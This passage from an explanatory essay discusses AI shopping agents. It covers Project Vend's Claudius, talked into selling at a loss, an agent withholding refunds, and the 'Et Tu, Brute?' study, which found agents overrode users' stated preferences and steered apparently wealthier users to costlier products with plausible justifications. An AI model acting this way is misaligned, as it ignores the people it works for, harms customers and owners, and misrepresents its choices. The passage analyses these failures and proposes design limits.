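The best-known real shop failed in the opposite way. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon ran Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces the prompt, which was close to the one in the simulation. In the prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, its task was "to generate profits", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

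The agent lost money. Customers could message it on Slack, the office chat system, to ask for products or a better price, and they talked it into selling some things at a heavy loss.

A later version in the offices of *The Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000 and used two agents, one as shopkeeper and one as its chief executive. The chief executive agent did not help much. The shop ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and Futurism reports that these purchases ruined it.

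In both cases the measure itself fell, so neither is a proxy failure like Wells Fargo's. The owners had asked for profit, and the agent did not pursue it hard enough. Its customers benefited, and Gupta and Lehmann would call them free riders.

This is likely because developers train chat models to please the person they are talking to, and a colleague on Slack who wants a discount looks much like a user who wants help. An agent trained this way may follow a customer's request for a bargain over its instructions to make a profit because the customer's request is more recent and more insistent.

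Anthropic and Andon later moved Claudius to newer models and gave it better tools, but no special training in running a shop. The tools included a customer database and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Without seeing those costs, a shopkeeper may not notice that an item is selling at a loss.

Much the same instruction led an agent to give discounts too readily in 2025 and another to withhold refunds it owed customers in 2026. The models had changed, and so had the customers, who were real people in one case and simulated in the other. Nobody has separated the two effects. But an owner who had tested only the first shop would have written rules against giving discounts, which would not stop an agent from withholding refunds.

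### Agents that shop for the customer

Unlike Vending-Bench agents, which work for the seller, some agents work for the buyer. A user asks for a hotel or a pair of headphones, and the agent searches and recommends one. This should be the easiest case, because the agent's only job is to increase value to the customer.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested 13 models from four independently trained families in 325,000 experiments across three kinds of shopping. It found that agents systematically changed their recommendations according to how rich the user seemed, without being told to. In most cases, they overrode the user's preferences and recommended more expensive products to wealthier users.

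The agents could infer users' wealth without being told their income. A personal agent may be able to read its user's emails, calendar or past orders, and it can infer a good deal about wealth from a ski trip or a school's name. Hiding individual details did not prevent this, because the remaining ones still indicated the user's wealth. The health-care algorithm produced racially unequal results without using race for a similar reason.

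With an average of 25,000 experiments per model, even a tiny difference in recommendations would be detectable, so the size of the extra cost matters as much as its existence. The range of models makes it unlikely that one company's training caused it.

An agent does not have to be disloyal to do this. Suppose it scores each product as

score = quality − w × price,

where w is the importance of price to this user. It guesses w from what it knows about the user, and it guesses a lower value for someone who seems rich. The table shows invented scores for three kettles.

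| Kettle | Price | Quality | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $40 | 50 | 10 | 34 |
| Middle | $58 | 60 | 2 | 36.8 |
| Smart | $80 | 70 | −10 | 38 |

The agent recommends the basic kettle to a user with w = 1 and the smart one to a user with w = 0.4. If both users asked only for "a good kettle", this choice is defensible, and a human shop assistant might do the same. Some rich people would rather have the better kettle than the $40.

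Suppose the richer user asks for the cheapest kettle. Taken literally, the request requires no guessing, and the answer is the basic kettle. But an agent may treat "cheapest" as a hint that price matters more than usual. If it would otherwise have used w = 0.2 for this user and doubles that to 0.4, it still recommends the $80 kettle. It could even describe this as the cheapest kettle that is good enough for her, although it decided for itself what is good enough.

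A hard price limit removes products from the list before the agent scores them. A $60 limit excludes the smart kettle, whatever the agent believes about the user. The richer user then gets the middle kettle for $58, while the other user still gets the basic one for $40. The limit reduces the overpayment from $40 to $18, but below the limit, what the richer user pays still depends on the agent's guess about her wealth.

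*Et Tu, Brute?* argues that hiding data from agents is not enough and that designers should also restrict how agents use it. It calls the problem "adversarial delegation". A user who wants a hotel near her meeting needs the agent to read her calendar, and the agent cannot forget what else it saw there. A designer could instead require the agent to give everyone who makes the same request the same recommendation, unless the user asks for a personal one.

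Users can't easily notice the problem. British insurance customers could at least get a new quote from a comparison website and see that it was lower. Someone who asks an agent for a kettle sees one recommendation and a plausible reason for it, but not what the agent would have recommended to a poorer user.

When the user pays for the agent and nobody else gains from more expensive purchases, the extra spending is a proxy failure. If the developer also earns a commission on each sale, it profits from the extra spending. The behavior is then a conflict of interest, even though the developer never had to tell the agent to overspend.
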